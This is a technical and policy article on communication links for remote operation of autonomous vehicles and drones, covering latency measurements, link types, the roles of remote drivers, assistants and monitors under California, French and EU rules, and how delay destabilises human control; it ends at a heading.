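# Communication links and monitoring in the remote control of autonomous systems

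## What a remote control link carries and where its delay comes from

Remote operation means controlling or supervising a vehicle, aircraft, ship, robot or weapon from somewhere other than on board. *Teleoperation Technologies for Enhancing Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Lu, Zhong and Shi, 2022) traces the idea to the remotely controllable weapons of the 1870s. Current uses range from military drones with crews on another continent to self-driving taxis whose software sends a person a request for advice at a confusing junction. The person works at a remote station, which is the workplace and its equipment, and depends on a command and control (C2) link, the two-way data connection between the station and the machine. How fast and dependable the link must be varies with what the person uses it to do, and much of the engineering and regulation of remote operation depends on that relationship.

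### Two directions

The uplink carries commands to the machine, and the downlink brings back video, status reports and alerts. A toy car needs only an uplink, because its owner can see it. Once the car goes round a corner, the owner can still send commands but cannot see how it responds.

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes this distinction in its 2008 terminology for unmanned systems. In remote control, the operator controls the machine continuously "via only her/his direct observation". In teleoperation, the operator works from "sensory feedback" and either controls the actuators directly (the devices that move the steering, brakes or other parts) or keeps assigning small successive goals. A remote controller also gets feedback, but by watching the machine rather than through a link. Other sources sometimes use the terms differently. Lu and colleagues, for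 instance, use "remote control" for steering and braking by video, which is teleoperation in NIST's terms.

"Uplink" and "downlink" are more confusing. Below, "uplink" always means towards the machine, but mobile-network engineers use the terms the other way round, with "uplink" meaning from the handset or vehicle towards the network. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (Cauchi, Solida and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses "uplink" for the video leaving a car.

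A remote control link carries much more data from the vehicle to the operator than it carries back. One hypothetical example is a self-driving delivery van with a top speed of 50 km/h, four cameras and connections to two cellular networks, which a remote operator can either advise or drive. According to Lu and colleagues, high-resolution video needs 4 to 10 megabits per second (Mb/s) or more, so four such streams need at least 16 to 40 Mb/s. Steering and braking commands, sent as a hundred 100-byte messages a second, need only 0.08 Mb/s.

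### From the camera to the wheels

Latency is the time between an event at one end of the link and its effect at the other. To see where latency builds up, suppose a cyclist pulls out in front of the van while a remote driver is steering it.

The camera's sensor collects light, reads out an image and passes it to a computer in the van. The computer compresses, or encodes, the image, mostly by storing only what has changed since earlier frames. It then cuts the encoded image into packets, small addressed blocks of data, which queue for the radio. The radio sends them to a base station or satellite, and they cross fixed networks to the remote station. A computer there reassembles and decodes the frame, and the screen shows it at its next refresh. Engineers call the time from capture to full display glass-to-glass latency, after the glass of the lens and the screen.

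The driver sees the cyclist and turns the wheel. The station reads the wheel's new position and sends it back across the network as a command, which the van's computer translates into an instruction for the steering actuator. Command latency is the time from the driver's input to the command's arrival at the actuator. The loop delay is the sum of glass-to-glass latency and command latency, and the driver's reaction time adds further delay.

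*End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (Provost, Hawlader and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the delay along this chain for a research car in Luxembourg. The researchers fixed gyroscopes to the steering wheels at both ends, put a small lamp in front of the car's camera and a light sensor on the remote screen, and synchronised the clocks by GPS. The car stood in a car park and was connected over a commercial 5G network. The total delay averaged 499 milliseconds (ms), made up roughly as follows.

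| Stage | Delay (ms) |
|---|---|
| Camera, until the frame reaches the car's computer | 120 |
| Preparing the frame for transmission | 39 |
| Network, car to station | 15 |
| Processing at the station | 10 |
| Screen refresh | 8 |
| Reading the remote steering wheel | 5 |
| Processing the command at both ends | 20 |
| Network, station to car | 10 |
| Steering controller and mechanics | 270 |

The network accounts for about 25 ms of this, or 5 per cent, so moving from 4G to 5G only reduced the median total from 516 to 498 ms. The 5G service shared its core network with 4G, which limited the possible improvement. The two largest entries, for the camera and the steering, are less certain because Provost and colleagues did not measure them directly. They subtracted the known stages from the measured totals, so any delay they missed elsewhere is included in one of these two figures. The camera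 figure is at least plausible, because a similar camera plugged straight into a computer showed delays of 100 ms or more.

The measured delay also depends on where the measurement ends. The final 270 ms includes the physical movement of the steering. If command latency ends when the command reaches the actuator, the uplink side of this car takes about 36 ms and the full loop about 230 ms, less than half the headline number. Published latencies for remote driving often differ in this way, so it is hard to compare two of them without checking what each includes.

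Glass-to-glass figures are easier to compare. Testouri, Elghazaly and Frank, in *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), recorded an average of 202 ms over 5G with an earlier set-up of the Luxembourg car. A vehicle at 30 km/h covers about 1.7 metres in that time. Cauchi and colleagues found 150 to 160 ms on a laboratory bench in Modena, to which a radio link would add further delay. Lv, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TeleMultiStream*, reached about 60 ms with a robot's stereo camera on a wired local network, compared with 82 ms for an existing reference system. Much of their method consists of replacing a frame that is queuing for the encoder when a newer one arrives. Three simultaneous high-resolution streams raised the delay to between 88 and 94 ms, as the cameras competed for the same processors and network. These delays would be longer over a radio link. Even so, the spread between 60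 and 200 ms is several times what a faster radio could save, and most of it comes from cameras, software and screens that the operator of a service can choose.

### Bandwidth, jitter and packet loss

A description of a link should include its bandwidth, the amount of data it can carry per second, as well as its average delay. When a video stream exceeds the bandwidth, packets queue and each frame is delayed longer than the one before, unless the encoder lowers the picture quality or the sender drops frames.

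Jitter is the variation in latency from one packet or frame to the next. It comes partly from the network and partly from differences in the size of the video frames. The compressed frames in the Luxembourg car ranged from 10 to 50 kilobits. At the throughput Provost and colleagues observed, the smallest would take about 7 ms to send and the largest about 36 ms. A receiver can hide jitter by holding frames briefly in a buffer and releasing them at an even pace, but this delays every frame.

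Packet loss is the share of packets that never arrive. For live control, a packet that arrives too late is also lost. The receiver can request a missing packet again, but this adds a round trip. Most compressed frames record only changes, so one missing frame can also spoil those that follow until the sender transmits a complete picture. In the system that Lv and colleagues built, the receiver first requests the missing packet and can request a complete picture if the decoder cannot recover. Sending complete pictures more often shortens the freeze on the operator's screen but uses more bandwidth.

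Each new steering command makes the previous one obsolete, so there is little point in resending one that was lost. The Luxembourg prototype nevertheless sent its commands over TCP, the standard internet protocol that resends lost data and delivers everything in order. A missing command therefore delays the newer ones behind it.

### Four kinds of link

In the most useful comparison of links on moving vehicles, *Towards Reliable Connectivity* (2025), Ramírez-Arroyo, Peñaherrera-Pulla and Mogensen drove two vehicles close together through Copenhagen's city centre, its suburbs and a forest. The vehicles carried equipment for two 5G operators and two low-orbit satellite networks, Starlink and OneWeb. The researchers sent a packet every 2 ms in each direction, at 5 Mb/s each way, and timed the two directions separately. In Modena, Cauchi and colleagues sent the same video simultaneously over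 5G and over direct short-range radio to roadside receivers.

| Link | Reach | One-way network delay | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct radio | Line of sight to a station or roadside receiver | 2–3 ms (Modena) | Abrupt loss behind buildings or past the last receiver |
| Cellular | Wherever the operator has base stations | 13–22 ms, medians in central Copenhagen | Late packets from congestion or weak signal |
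| Low-orbit satellite | Almost worldwide, under open sky | 36–43 ms (Starlink) and 57–89 ms (OneWeb), same streets | Breaks of seconds when something blocks the sky |
| Geostationary satellite | The side of the Earth the satellite faces | 239–279 ms from distance alone | Blocked view of one fixed point in the sky |

Direct radio is the fastest link where it works. In Modena, its packets arrived before the 5G copies 96.7 per cent of the time, but its coverage was close to all or nothing. The 5G signal degraded more gradually, and delivery fell to about 90 per cent in dense streets and at complex junctions. Cauchi and colleagues conclude that a remote driving service should use both, with direct radio at the most dangerous places.

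The median cellular delays seem low enough for the van, but the slowest packets are more of a concern, and they are concentrated in the direction that carries the video. In central Copenhagen, the slowest 1 per cent of packets from the vehicle took more than 130 ms on both networks, compared with 63 and 31 ms for packets towards it. In the forest, with one base station per operator within two kilometres, 4 per cent of packets from the vehicle on one network and 26 per cent on the other took longer than half a second. Ramírez-Arroyo and colleagues attribute the imbalance largely to transmission power, which is far more restricted in a vehicle's modem than in a base station. This is a problem for remote driving, where all the heavy traffic comes from the vehicle. The test stream was also only about as large as one camera's.

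Distance adds little delay on links through low-orbit satellites. A signal takes several milliseconds to reach a satellite overhead and at most about 20 ms to reach one on the horizon, according to a correction by Wood (2018), in *RFC Errata*, to an internet standards document that had given 80 ms. Starlink reports a median round trip of 25.7 ms for its US customers at peak hours in June 2025, with fewer than 1 per cent of measurements above 55 ms, but most of its terminals are at fixed sites. On the Copenhagen vehicles in the city centre, Starlink was unavailable or had a delay of more than half a second for 12 per cent of the time towards the vehicle and 17 per cent from it. For OneWeb the shares were 19 and 21 per cent. In the suburbs they fell to 2 or 3 per cent. Many breaks came at junctions, where turning changes which part of the sky is in the antenna's view. One right-angle turn cut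 OneWeb off for more than 20 seconds, long enough for the van to travel about 280 metres at top speed.

*Demystifying Starlink Network Performance under Vehicular Mobility with Dynamic Beam Switching* (Zhao, Baude and colleagues, 2026) examines the causes of outages over about 500 km of driving in the American Midwest. A Starlink terminal changes satellite every 15 seconds. If a bridge, road sign or tree blocks its satellite between changes, it tries others, sometimes failing several times. This search took up as much as 45 per cent of total outage time. Average delay is therefore a poor guide to whether a link is usable on the move. Engineers describe that usability by availability (whether the link works when needed), continuity (whether it keeps working through a task) and integrity (whether it keeps undetected errors out of the data).

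### The geostationary minimum

A geostationary satellite circles the Earth once a day above the equator and so appears to stand still. That requires an altitude of 35,786 km. A signal from the ground to the satellite and back down therefore travels at least

2 × 35,786 km = 71,572 km,

and at the speed of light, 299,792 km per second, this takes

71,572 ÷ 299,792 ≈ 0.239 seconds.

Remote driving over a geostationary satellite needs two passes through the satellite, one to send the view to the driver and one to send the command to the machine, which together take about 0.48 seconds. Minoli, in an introduction to satellite communications, gives the same minimum, 238 ms one way and 476 ms for an exchange. This minimum applies only to stations directly beneath the satellite. For stations at the edge of the satellite's view, *Enhancing TCP Over Satellite Channels using Standard Mechanisms* (Allman,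 Glover and Sanchez, 1999) gives 279 ms for one pass and at least 558 ms for a message and its reply.

At 50 km/h the van would move 6.6 metres during the 0.48 seconds, which excludes any delay from cameras, computers or humans. If the Luxembourg car used such a satellite in place of 5G, its total delay would rise from half a second to about 0.95 seconds. The network's share would rise from a twentieth to a half, and better equipment could reduce only the other half.

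Real services take longer than the minimum. The consumer technology site Techlicious reports round trips above 670 ms for the geostationary internet providers HughesNet and Viasat in early 2026. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* (Thirtyacre, 2022) gives a one-way delay of 0.25 to 1.0 seconds for military drones beyond the horizon, which would mean a round trip of 0.5 to 2 seconds. That range comes from a 2005 Dutch report, and newer systems may be faster. The path from a ground station through fixed networks to a satellite and down to the aircraft limits how much faster they can be.

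### What autonomy on board changes

Crews still fly armed drones over such links. According to the US Air Force fact sheet *MQ-9 Reaper*, from Air Combat Command, the main way to operate that aircraft is for a crew in the continental United States to control the entire mission beyond line of sight. Landing long required a separate launch and landing crew with a direct radio link. *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how automatic take-off and landing removes the need for both. The aircraft's computer makes the quick corrections near the runway, so the crew no longer needs a link fast enough to make them by hand.

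*Advice, not control* (2026), a statement by the US robotaxi company Waymo, gives median one-way delays of about 150 ms to the company's American centres and 250 ms to those abroad. At 250 ms each way, the van would travel 7 metres during a round trip, a serious handicap for someone steering it. Waymo's remote assistants answer questions from the car rather than steer it. The car keeps driving itself and can reject their answers, so a half-second delay is probably tolerable in most situations.

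Monitoring is still needed, but it can shift from remote staff to the car's software. Waymo says that its assistants do not continuously watch any vehicle, and about 70 on duty are too few to watch 3,000 cars. The software therefore has to detect when the car needs help. If it misreads a scene without detecting a problem, it sends no request, and someone or something else has to catch the error.

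The car may also be less able to protect itself against bad advice than the companies claim. All seven US operators covered in a 2026 report by Senator Markey's office said their vehicles would ignore dangerous instructions, but the report notes that a federal accident investigation involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this. If a wrong answer can get through, the remote assistant needs a current and complete view of the scene, and the case for accepting a slow link is weaker than the companies suggest. Senator Markey's office argues that a vehicle with nobody aboard to take over needs stricter safeguards on remote assistance than one with a safety driver. According to Lu and colleagues, Germany's 2021 law on self-driving vehicles leaves the driving system in control at all times and does not require one person to watch each vehicle, but it does require a continuous data connection.

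## Deciding what the remote person does and what they must see

The requirements for a remote control link depend on the job of the person using it. A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates in real time. A remote assistant gives information, advice or new goals while the vehicle drives itself. A monitor watches for trouble and can order the vehicle to stop, but does nothing else. One person often does more than one of these jobs.

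| Job | Information from the vehicle | Information to the vehicle | How fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote driving | Continuous video on all sides, speed, steering angle, warnings, age of the picture | Steering, braking and accelerator commands, many times a second | A fraction of a second, throughout |
| Remote assistance | The vehicle's question, its planned path, views of the scene, position and speed | An answer, a new route or goal, or an order to stop | Seconds if the vehicle is waiting, less if it is moving |
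| Monitoring with power to stop | Position, speed, faults and state of the link, with video on demand | An order to stop | Status about once a second, without gaps |

The last column gives only orders of magnitude. At its top speed of 50 km/h, the example van covers almost 14 metres a second, so when a remote driver sees a picture that is 200 ms old, the van is already about 3 metres further on. The driver also needs to know how old the picture is, because a frozen image of an empty street looks much like a live one.

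Suppose instead that the van stops behind a parked lorry and asks an assistant whether it may cross the centre line. A picture three seconds old can show that the lorry is parked, but not that the oncoming lane is still clear. A sensible design lets the assistant judge whether the lorry is parked and leaves the van to judge whether the lane is clear, checking it again just before moving. The assistant's answer should also expire after a short time, in case the link delivers it late.

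A monitor's order to stop is useful against a problem that persists, such as a van heading for a street that firefighters have closed, but it comes too slowly to rely on for emergency braking. If the monitor takes five seconds to notice a problem and react, a van moving at 50 km/h travels about 70 metres in that time. The monitor also needs a steady flow of status messages, because otherwise a van with nothing to report looks the same as one with a dead link.

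### When the job description is wrong

The most dangerous mistake is to treat remote driving as assistance. If an assistant draws a 50-metre path on a screen and the van follows it, checking for obstacles, the assistant is clearly giving advice. If the assistant draws half a metre at a time and watches the result before drawing more, the van still turns its own wheels, but the person is making most of the driving decisions and needs a picture nearly as up to date as a remote driver's. In NIST's terminology, a person who keeps assigning small successive goals is a teleoperator. A company that calls this person an assistant may give them a link, a screen and training that are unsuited to the work.

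The opposite mistake is to describe an assistant or a monitor as someone who supervises the driving. Regulators, passengers and police may then believe that a person is watching the road when nobody is. The software's designers may also rely on that person to catch errors they cannot see.

### The van's traffic

The jobs also differ in how much data they need. If each of the van's four cameras sends video at 5 Mb/s, the downlink must carry

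4 × 5 Mb/s = 20 Mb/s.

A remote driver's commands still need only 0.08 Mb/s on the uplink, or about 0.1 Mb/s with the addresses attached to each packet. The video needs 250 times as much capacity as the commands without addresses, which amounts to 9 gigabytes per hour of remote driving. Sending a full copy over each of the van's two cellular networks keeps the picture uninterrupted if either network fails, but doubles the total data. Each network must then carry four times the traffic of the Copenhagen test stream, in the direction where that stream's delays were worst.

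Assistance uses far less data overall than remote driving. If the van needs help twice an hour and each request takes 30 seconds of full video, the total is 150 megabytes an hour, a sixtieth as much. But the peak rate is still 20 Mb/s, and several vans may well need help at the same time. Ten vans stopped at one flooded junction would need 200 Mb/s from the local base stations. A monitor who receives ten 500-byte status messages a second needs only 0.04 Mb/s until something goes wrong and they ask for video.

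A service can reduce the peak data rate by sending the front view at full quality and the others at, say, 1 Mb/s each, for a total of 8 Mb/s. Whether that is safe depends on the job. It might be enough for an assistant looking at an obstruction ahead, but not for a remote driver reversing out of a blocked street.

### California's single remote operator

California first regulated these jobs as one role and later as two. The 2018 version of *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the rules of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, had only the remote operator, a licensed person outside the driver's seat who engaged and monitored the vehicle and could talk to its occupants. The remote operator might "also have the ability" to drive the vehicle or make it reach a minimal risk condition, but the rules did not require this.

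To test without a driver on board, a manufacturer had to certify that a communication link gave the remote operator the vehicle's location and status. The link also had to let the operator and any passengers talk to each other if a failure endangered the passengers or stopped the vehicle from working as intended. The manufacturer had to monitor the vehicle and the link continuously and explain how it would do so. CalChamber's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), a summary from the state's chamber of commerce, lists a similar link among the conditions for public use. The testing rules set no figures for delay, bandwidth or reliability, and did not require video.

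Researchers at UC Davis criticised the state for not specifying the details of the two-way link. They took this as a sign that the state did not understand what remote operation can and cannot do. They called for standards to measure and validate the performance of remote driving, and for research into the limits of the networks it relies on.

The criticism is fair, though a link for status reports and conversation hardly needs a strict delay limit. The bigger problem was that the same rules covered much more demanding work. They defined an autonomous test vehicle as one that needed a test driver or remote operator "to continuously supervise" its driving, which nobody can do with only a location and a status report. A company could therefore have met the link requirement with equipment that was useless for this supervision, or for the remote driving that the rules also allowed.

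### Drivers and assistants since 2026

The California DMV approved new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Fredly's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The 2026 version of the DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* replaces the remote operator with two roles. A remote driver performs part or all of the dynamic driving task, the real-time work of driving, including steering, braking and watching the road. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, or alerts it that it needs to reach a minimal risk condition. The assistant can also give the vehicle new goals, but cannot drive it. The term "remote operations support" covers both roles, as well as customer support and dispatching.

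Under these definitions, a person who operates the brakes in real time is a remote driver, while one who tells the automated system to stop is an assistant. A monitor who can order a stop but cannot set new goals does not clearly fit either role. The rules partly address this by requiring every driver and assistant to be able to immobilise the vehicle and bring it to a controlled stop in its current path.

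Section 227.38 treats remote drivers much like people who test vehicles from the driver's seat. A remote driver needs a permit from the department and a driving licence held for at least three years. Recent at-fault crashes involving injury disqualify a candidate, as does a conviction for driving under the influence in the past ten years. The manufacturer must describe the driving tasks it will assign and the circumstances in which remote driving may occur. It must also train and certify each driver for each task and explain how it will prevent fatigue.

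Section 227.40 sets lighter requirements for assistants, who need a valid driving licence, and training and certification for each type of request they answer, but no permit. The California DMV had first proposed permits for both roles. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department dropped them for assistants after companies objected that an assistant does not perform the driving task. The department also accepted that permits would be a burden in a job with high staff turnover. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, had supported permits for both roles.

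The department's reasoning follows from its definitions, but it depends on the vehicle rejecting bad advice, and the accident investigation cited by Senator Markey's office calls this into question. If a wrong answer can endanger a vehicle, the assistant's competence matters almost as much as a driver's, even though the assistant does not steer. Training assistants for each type of request addresses some of this risk, but the department has less oversight of them than it first intended.

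SFMTA also questioned whether the proposed rules for remote drivers were adequate. It discussed the department's earlier description of a remote driver as "akin to a test driver". The comparison works for driving records and licences but not for the communication link, because a test driver can still look out of the window and reach the brake pedal when every network is down.

Section 227.42 contains the requirements for the link. The vehicle must be able to seek and receive remote support, and the link must carry the vehicle's location and status. Passenger vehicles also need two-way communication with the people on board. The manufacturer must use a redundant communications network to monitor the vehicle and the link continuously. It must also state what data it monitors, what happens if the link degrades or fails, and who deals with a vehicle that has reached a minimal risk condition.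 The application must include photographs of the screens, steering wheels, joysticks or keyboards at the remote station, which makes it harder to present a station used for driving as one used only for advice.

These provisions clearly improve on the 2018 text, but the redundancy requirement is narrower than it first appears. It concerns monitoring the vehicle and the link, so a company could meet it by sending small status messages over a second network while sending all the video for a remote driver over a single network.

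California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same staff requirements, and nearly identical link requirements, to services open to the public.

### Delay disclosed but not limited

Before testing or deploying vehicles without a driver, a manufacturer must also describe its safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. In the part on remote operations, the manufacturer must state what triggers a request for assistance and how long a response takes. It must list the data the remote assistant receives, such as camera feeds and vehicle speed, and explain how they help the assistant understand the situation. It must also give the average and maximum latency between the vehicle and the assistant, and describe the tests that show the service works safely at those latencies.

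Neither the 2026 testing rules nor the deployment rules on permits, remote staff and links set a maximum latency. A company with a two-second delay could therefore get a permit if it persuaded the department that its vehicles were safe with that delay. Germany does set a numerical limit.

There is a good argument for California's approach. Half a second of delay matters much more to someone steering at 50 km/h than to someone advising a stationary van, so a single limit would be either too loose for the driver or needlessly strict for the assistant. The department reasons similarly about safety cases in general, arguing that manufacturers should set out the standards and methods they used because no single overarching safety standard exists for automated driving.

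The most surprising weakness of the disclosure rule is that its latency requirement mentions only the remote assistant. Delay matters most for the remote driver, but the same part of the safety case mentions that role only in connection with training. The department can ask for more, since the list is not exhaustive, but a literal reading lets a manufacturer leave out the latency for remote drivers, which is the most important figure.

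The rules also do not define where latency begins and ends. An applicant with the Luxembourg research car could truthfully report 25 ms or 499 ms, depending on how much of the chain it counted. A maximum is also hard to interpret when a link can disappear for 20 seconds, because one applicant can report that as a 20-second delay while another counts it as a lost connection and leaves it out. It would help if the rules defined the start and end points and asked for the delay that 99 per cent of messages stay below, with interruptions listed separately.

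The figures may also go out of date. The department proposed that manufacturers submit a revised safety case within ten business days of a material change, but dropped this after companies objected that "material" was unclear and the burden too great. The department sees the safety case when a company applies for a permit or a significant change to one, or when the department requests information. Testing permits last two years, but deployment permits don't expire. A company running a public service must notify the department of changes to its remote staff within ten business days, but this requirement does not explicitly cover latency.

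Moving the remote staff could affect latency. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), a carmakers' trade group, opposed a draft requirement to keep all remote staff in California, and did not believe that an out-of-state location would raise latency concerns. This is plausible within the United States, because light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a 4,000 km cable adds only 20 ms each way. The argument is weaker for overseas centres. Waymo reports a median one-way delay 100 ms longer to its foreign centres than to its American ones. The adopted sections on remote drivers and assistants do not restrict where they work. That seems reasonable for advice to a waiting car, but a company that moved its remote drivers abroad should have to measure and justify the delay again.

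### Thirty seconds for first responders

The 2026 rules are much more exact about how quickly staff must answer the emergency services. From 1 July 2026, a manufacturer of driverless vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), such as the example van, must certify that it has a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials. Remote staff must answer within 30 seconds. The vehicle must also have a two-way voice device that lets a nearby official reach remote staff within 30 seconds of asking. For heavier vehicles, the plan for how first responders should deal with the vehicle must include a telephone line with the same time limit.

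Whoever answers must have "situational awareness" of the vehicle, a term the rules do not define. At a minimum, the person would need to know which vehicle the official is calling about, where it is, whether it is moving or carrying passengers, and what surrounds it, so seeing its position on a map would not be enough. A service whose staff do not normally watch the cameras must therefore find a free member of staff, identify the vehicle and bring up its video within the 30 seconds.

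Remote staff must also be able to immobilise the vehicle, let an official move it or make it move as the official directs. When officials send a message closing off an area, the manufacturer has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area. This limit applies only to issuing the direction, so some vehicles may not have received it or left the area when the two minutes end.

The telephone line and the voice device protect against different failures. If the van loses both cellular networks, its voice device will probably stop working too, but a firefighter can still telephone the company. The person who answers will then have only the last position and picture the van sent. An official on the scene may know far more than the remote staff, and the telephone procedure should allow for that.

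For some vehicles, remote staff need more than video. When emergency services divert an unoccupied heavy truck, the remote person must follow their directions and may not choose another route using only consumer maps, which do not show where that type of truck may legally go. The remote station therefore needs the truck's dimensions and weight and the restrictions on each road.

### Remote intervention in France

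French law defines the remote person's job more narrowly. The French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024), a non-binding guide, explains the country's rules for automated transport on predefined routes or zones. A 2021 decree defines remote intervention as activating or deactivating the system, instructing it to perform, change or interrupt a manoeuvre, approving a manoeuvre it has proposed, or changing its route or stops. The automated system performs the entire driving task throughout. It takes the instruction into account and remains responsible for carrying out the manoeuvre safely.

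European Union rules for approving fully automated vehicles make the same distinction. Under these rules, a remote intervention operator "shall not drive" the vehicle. California's remote assistant could do much of this operator's work, but its remote driver could not work under the EU rules. France requires anyone who carries out a remote intervention to be authorised and to hold a licence for that category of vehicle, whereas California accepts any valid driving licence from a remote assistant.

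The guide also separates driving decisions from business decisions. Telling a shuttle to turn off its route to avoid a hazard counts as remote intervention, but telling it to skip a stop because nobody is waiting does not. The French ministry associates intervention with decisions made over seconds, and gives the example of ten seconds' warning, or about 100 metres of travel at 30 to 50 km/h. This suggests a test for the van, since a person who has to react faster than that is probably doing a driver's job.

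The European rules are more specific than California's about what the remote person must be able to see. A vehicle whose safety relies on a remote operator must have cameras covering the passenger space and the surroundings. Passengers must have an audiovisual means of calling the operator, who must be able to open a powered service door remotely. The data recorder must also store the vehicle's requests to the operator and the operator's inputs. These records would help investigators decide whether someone had been advising the vehicle or, in effect, driving it. California's collision recorder rule mentions only the automated system's sensor data.

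If the remote operator turns or zooms a camera that the driving software also uses, the software may miss something important. The French ministry suggests allowing this only while the vehicle is stationary, or giving the operator separate cameras. The van's designers would face the same choice, and separate cameras would add to the 20 Mb/s if they sent their video alongside the existing four streams. Manufacturers told the ministry that remote control of this kind was not yet in operational use.

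The ministry does not count monitoring alone as remote intervention, so the licence requirement may not apply to it. But the ministry warns against dividing closely related work between people. When a vehicle meets a hazard, the person who decides what it should do needs to see the relevant pictures, because two people with different information may make inconsistent decisions.

A draft French decree on urban shuttles requires a shuttle to stop when a passenger presses the safety stop button between stations, unless the remote operator acknowledges the request first. The shuttle must stop as soon as it safely can, and within 30 seconds at most. It therefore stops even if the link is down or nobody answers, whereas California's 30-second rule depends on a person answering. The French ministry treats any link failure that prevents the operator from doing the job as a serious failure requiring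 a safety action, but sets no time limit.

### Whether remote driving should be compulsory

California lets manufacturers use remote drivers but does not require them to. Companies that rely on remote assistants have a reasonable case for keeping remote driving optional. Their vehicles are supposed to drive themselves at all times, so a slow or interrupted link should delay a journey without endangering anyone. A compulsory remote driving system would need a faster link and its own safety tests, and would give attackers another way to take control. The French ministry raises a similar concern that remote actions on a vehicle's connections and roadside equipment add to the operator's mental load and to cybersecurity risks.

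Companies made related objections to California's proposed requirements for emergency controls. Some that build vehicles with no steering wheel or pedals doubted that they could give first responders a way to move the vehicles. Other critics feared that published override instructions would invite misuse. The department agreed to require override instructions and training only for vehicles that have an override system.

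The counterargument is that advice is useless to a vehicle whose software cannot carry it out. California uses the term "vehicle immobilization" for a stop in a traffic lane after which someone must retrieve the vehicle or drive it, on the scene or remotely. Manufacturers must report these stops every month. If the vehicle has a steering wheel, an employee or a firefighter can drive it away. If it has none, the choice may be between a remote driver and a tow truck. Vehicles without a steering wheel therefore have the greatest need for some form of remote driving, and their makers also found the proposed emergency controls hardest to provide.

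Requiring companies to clear the road within a set time would answer this objection without dictating how they do it. The department took a step in that direction when it proposed that companies disclose their response times, locations and staff numbers for retrieving vehicles. It dropped the idea after companies argued that these vary too much with operating conditions. The rules require remote staff to answer a firefighter within 30 seconds but set no deadline for moving the vehicle out of the way.

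Remote driving for this purpose can be slow. At 5 km/h, the van would move only 0.7 metres during a half-second delay, compared with almost 7 metres at its top speed. For vehicles without a steering wheel, a requirement for remote driving at walking pace would be much easier to meet than one for driving in normal traffic. The European rules also allow a simpler method, in which someone within 10 metres who can see the vehicle directly moves it slowly with a handheld control. This method needs no long-distance link, but someone has to travel to the vehicle.

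## How delay affects the person in control

If a remote driver sees the road half a second late, the vehicle travels further before the driver reacts. Delay also makes steering harder, because the driver keeps correcting errors that have already changed. Suppose a gust pushes the example van to the right. The driver sees the drift late and steers left. The screen doesn't show the effect until the loop delay has passed, so the driver steers further left. By the time the screen shows the van returning to the middle of its lane, the van has already passed the middle, and the extra steering is still taking effect. The driver now steers right, again too late and too far. If each swing is larger than the last, the van weaves until it leaves the lane.

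### Phase lag

Control engineers measure this effect as phase lag, the fraction of a cycle by which a correction trails the error. For a pure delay it is

φ = ω × τ,

where ω is the angular frequency of the corrections in radians per second (rad/s) and τ is the delay in seconds. A driver correcting at 2 rad/s completes a full cycle of left and right about every 3.1 seconds. A delay of 0.2 s then causes a lag of 0.4 radians, or 23 degrees, and a delay of 0.5 s causes a lag of 1 radian, or 57 degrees.

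A correction that arrives without lag counters the error, but one that lags by 180 degrees, or half a cycle, arrives after the error has reversed and makes it worse. The driver and the vehicle already account for a good part of those 180 degrees, so the link only has to add the rest. McRuer and Jex (1967), in *A Review of Quasi-Linear Pilot Models*, describe how people adapt to the machine they control. Near the frequency that determines stability, person and machine together tend to behave like a simple system that, after a short delay, reduces the error at a rate proportional to its size. Without the delay, such a system lags by 90 degrees, which leaves another 90 degrees before the total reaches 180.

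If the driver's own delay is 0.3 s, it uses 34 of the 90 degrees of phase margin at 2 rad/s. Delay in the link further reduces the remaining 56 degrees.

| Loop delay | Lag from the link at 2 rad/s | Margin left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0° | 56° |
| 0.2 s | 23° | 33° |
| 0.5 s | 57° | −2°, so the swings grow |

The driver can recover the phase margin lost to delay by correcting more slowly. With a loop delay of 0.5 s, restoring the margin to 56 degrees requires slowing the corrections from 2 rad/s to 0.75 rad/s, or one cycle every 8.4 seconds. At 50 km/h the van covers about 116 metres in that time, so control is stable but the driver can do little about a sudden disturbance.

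This model covers only a person who reacts to errors. Real drivers also look ahead and start to turn before a bend, so they depend less on fresh feedback. Delay should therefore do the most harm when something unexpected happens or when the driver has to place the vehicle precisely. Stopping at a red light is simpler because the delay just adds to the stopping distance.

### Moving and waiting

The best-known early experiments on delay used remote manipulators rather than vehicles. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (Sheridan and Ferrell, 1963), people handled objects with a simple manipulator that responded about one to three seconds late. The operators soon gave up continuous control and instead made a small movement, waited to see the result, and then moved again.

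This strategy avoids oscillation because the operator never corrects an error before seeing the effect of the last correction. However, it adds at least one delay to every move, so a task with ten moves takes at least five seconds longer with a half-second delay and at least thirty seconds longer with a three-second delay. That may be acceptable for picking up a block, which stays still between moves, but a van at 50 km/h keeps travelling while its driver waits. A remote driver can therefore move and wait only at very low speed or by stopping between moves.

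Driving studies found problems at much shorter delays. In *Teleoperation: The Holy Grail to Solve Problems of Automated Driving?*, Neumeier and colleagues (2019) tested 28 people in several driving simulator scenarios. A delay of about 300 ms was enough to worsen their driving, and their confidence in remote driving fell during the study.

Simulators suit this kind of comparison because every participant can face the same road with the same delay. They are much less useful for deciding what delay is safe. Nobody in a simulator can be hurt, which may change how fast people drive and how hard they concentrate, and a session of about an hour shows little about what people learn over weeks. A sample of 28 can show that average performance gets worse, but it provides very little information about the worst driver in a hundred or about events that happen once in thousands of kilometres.

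### What automatic controllers show

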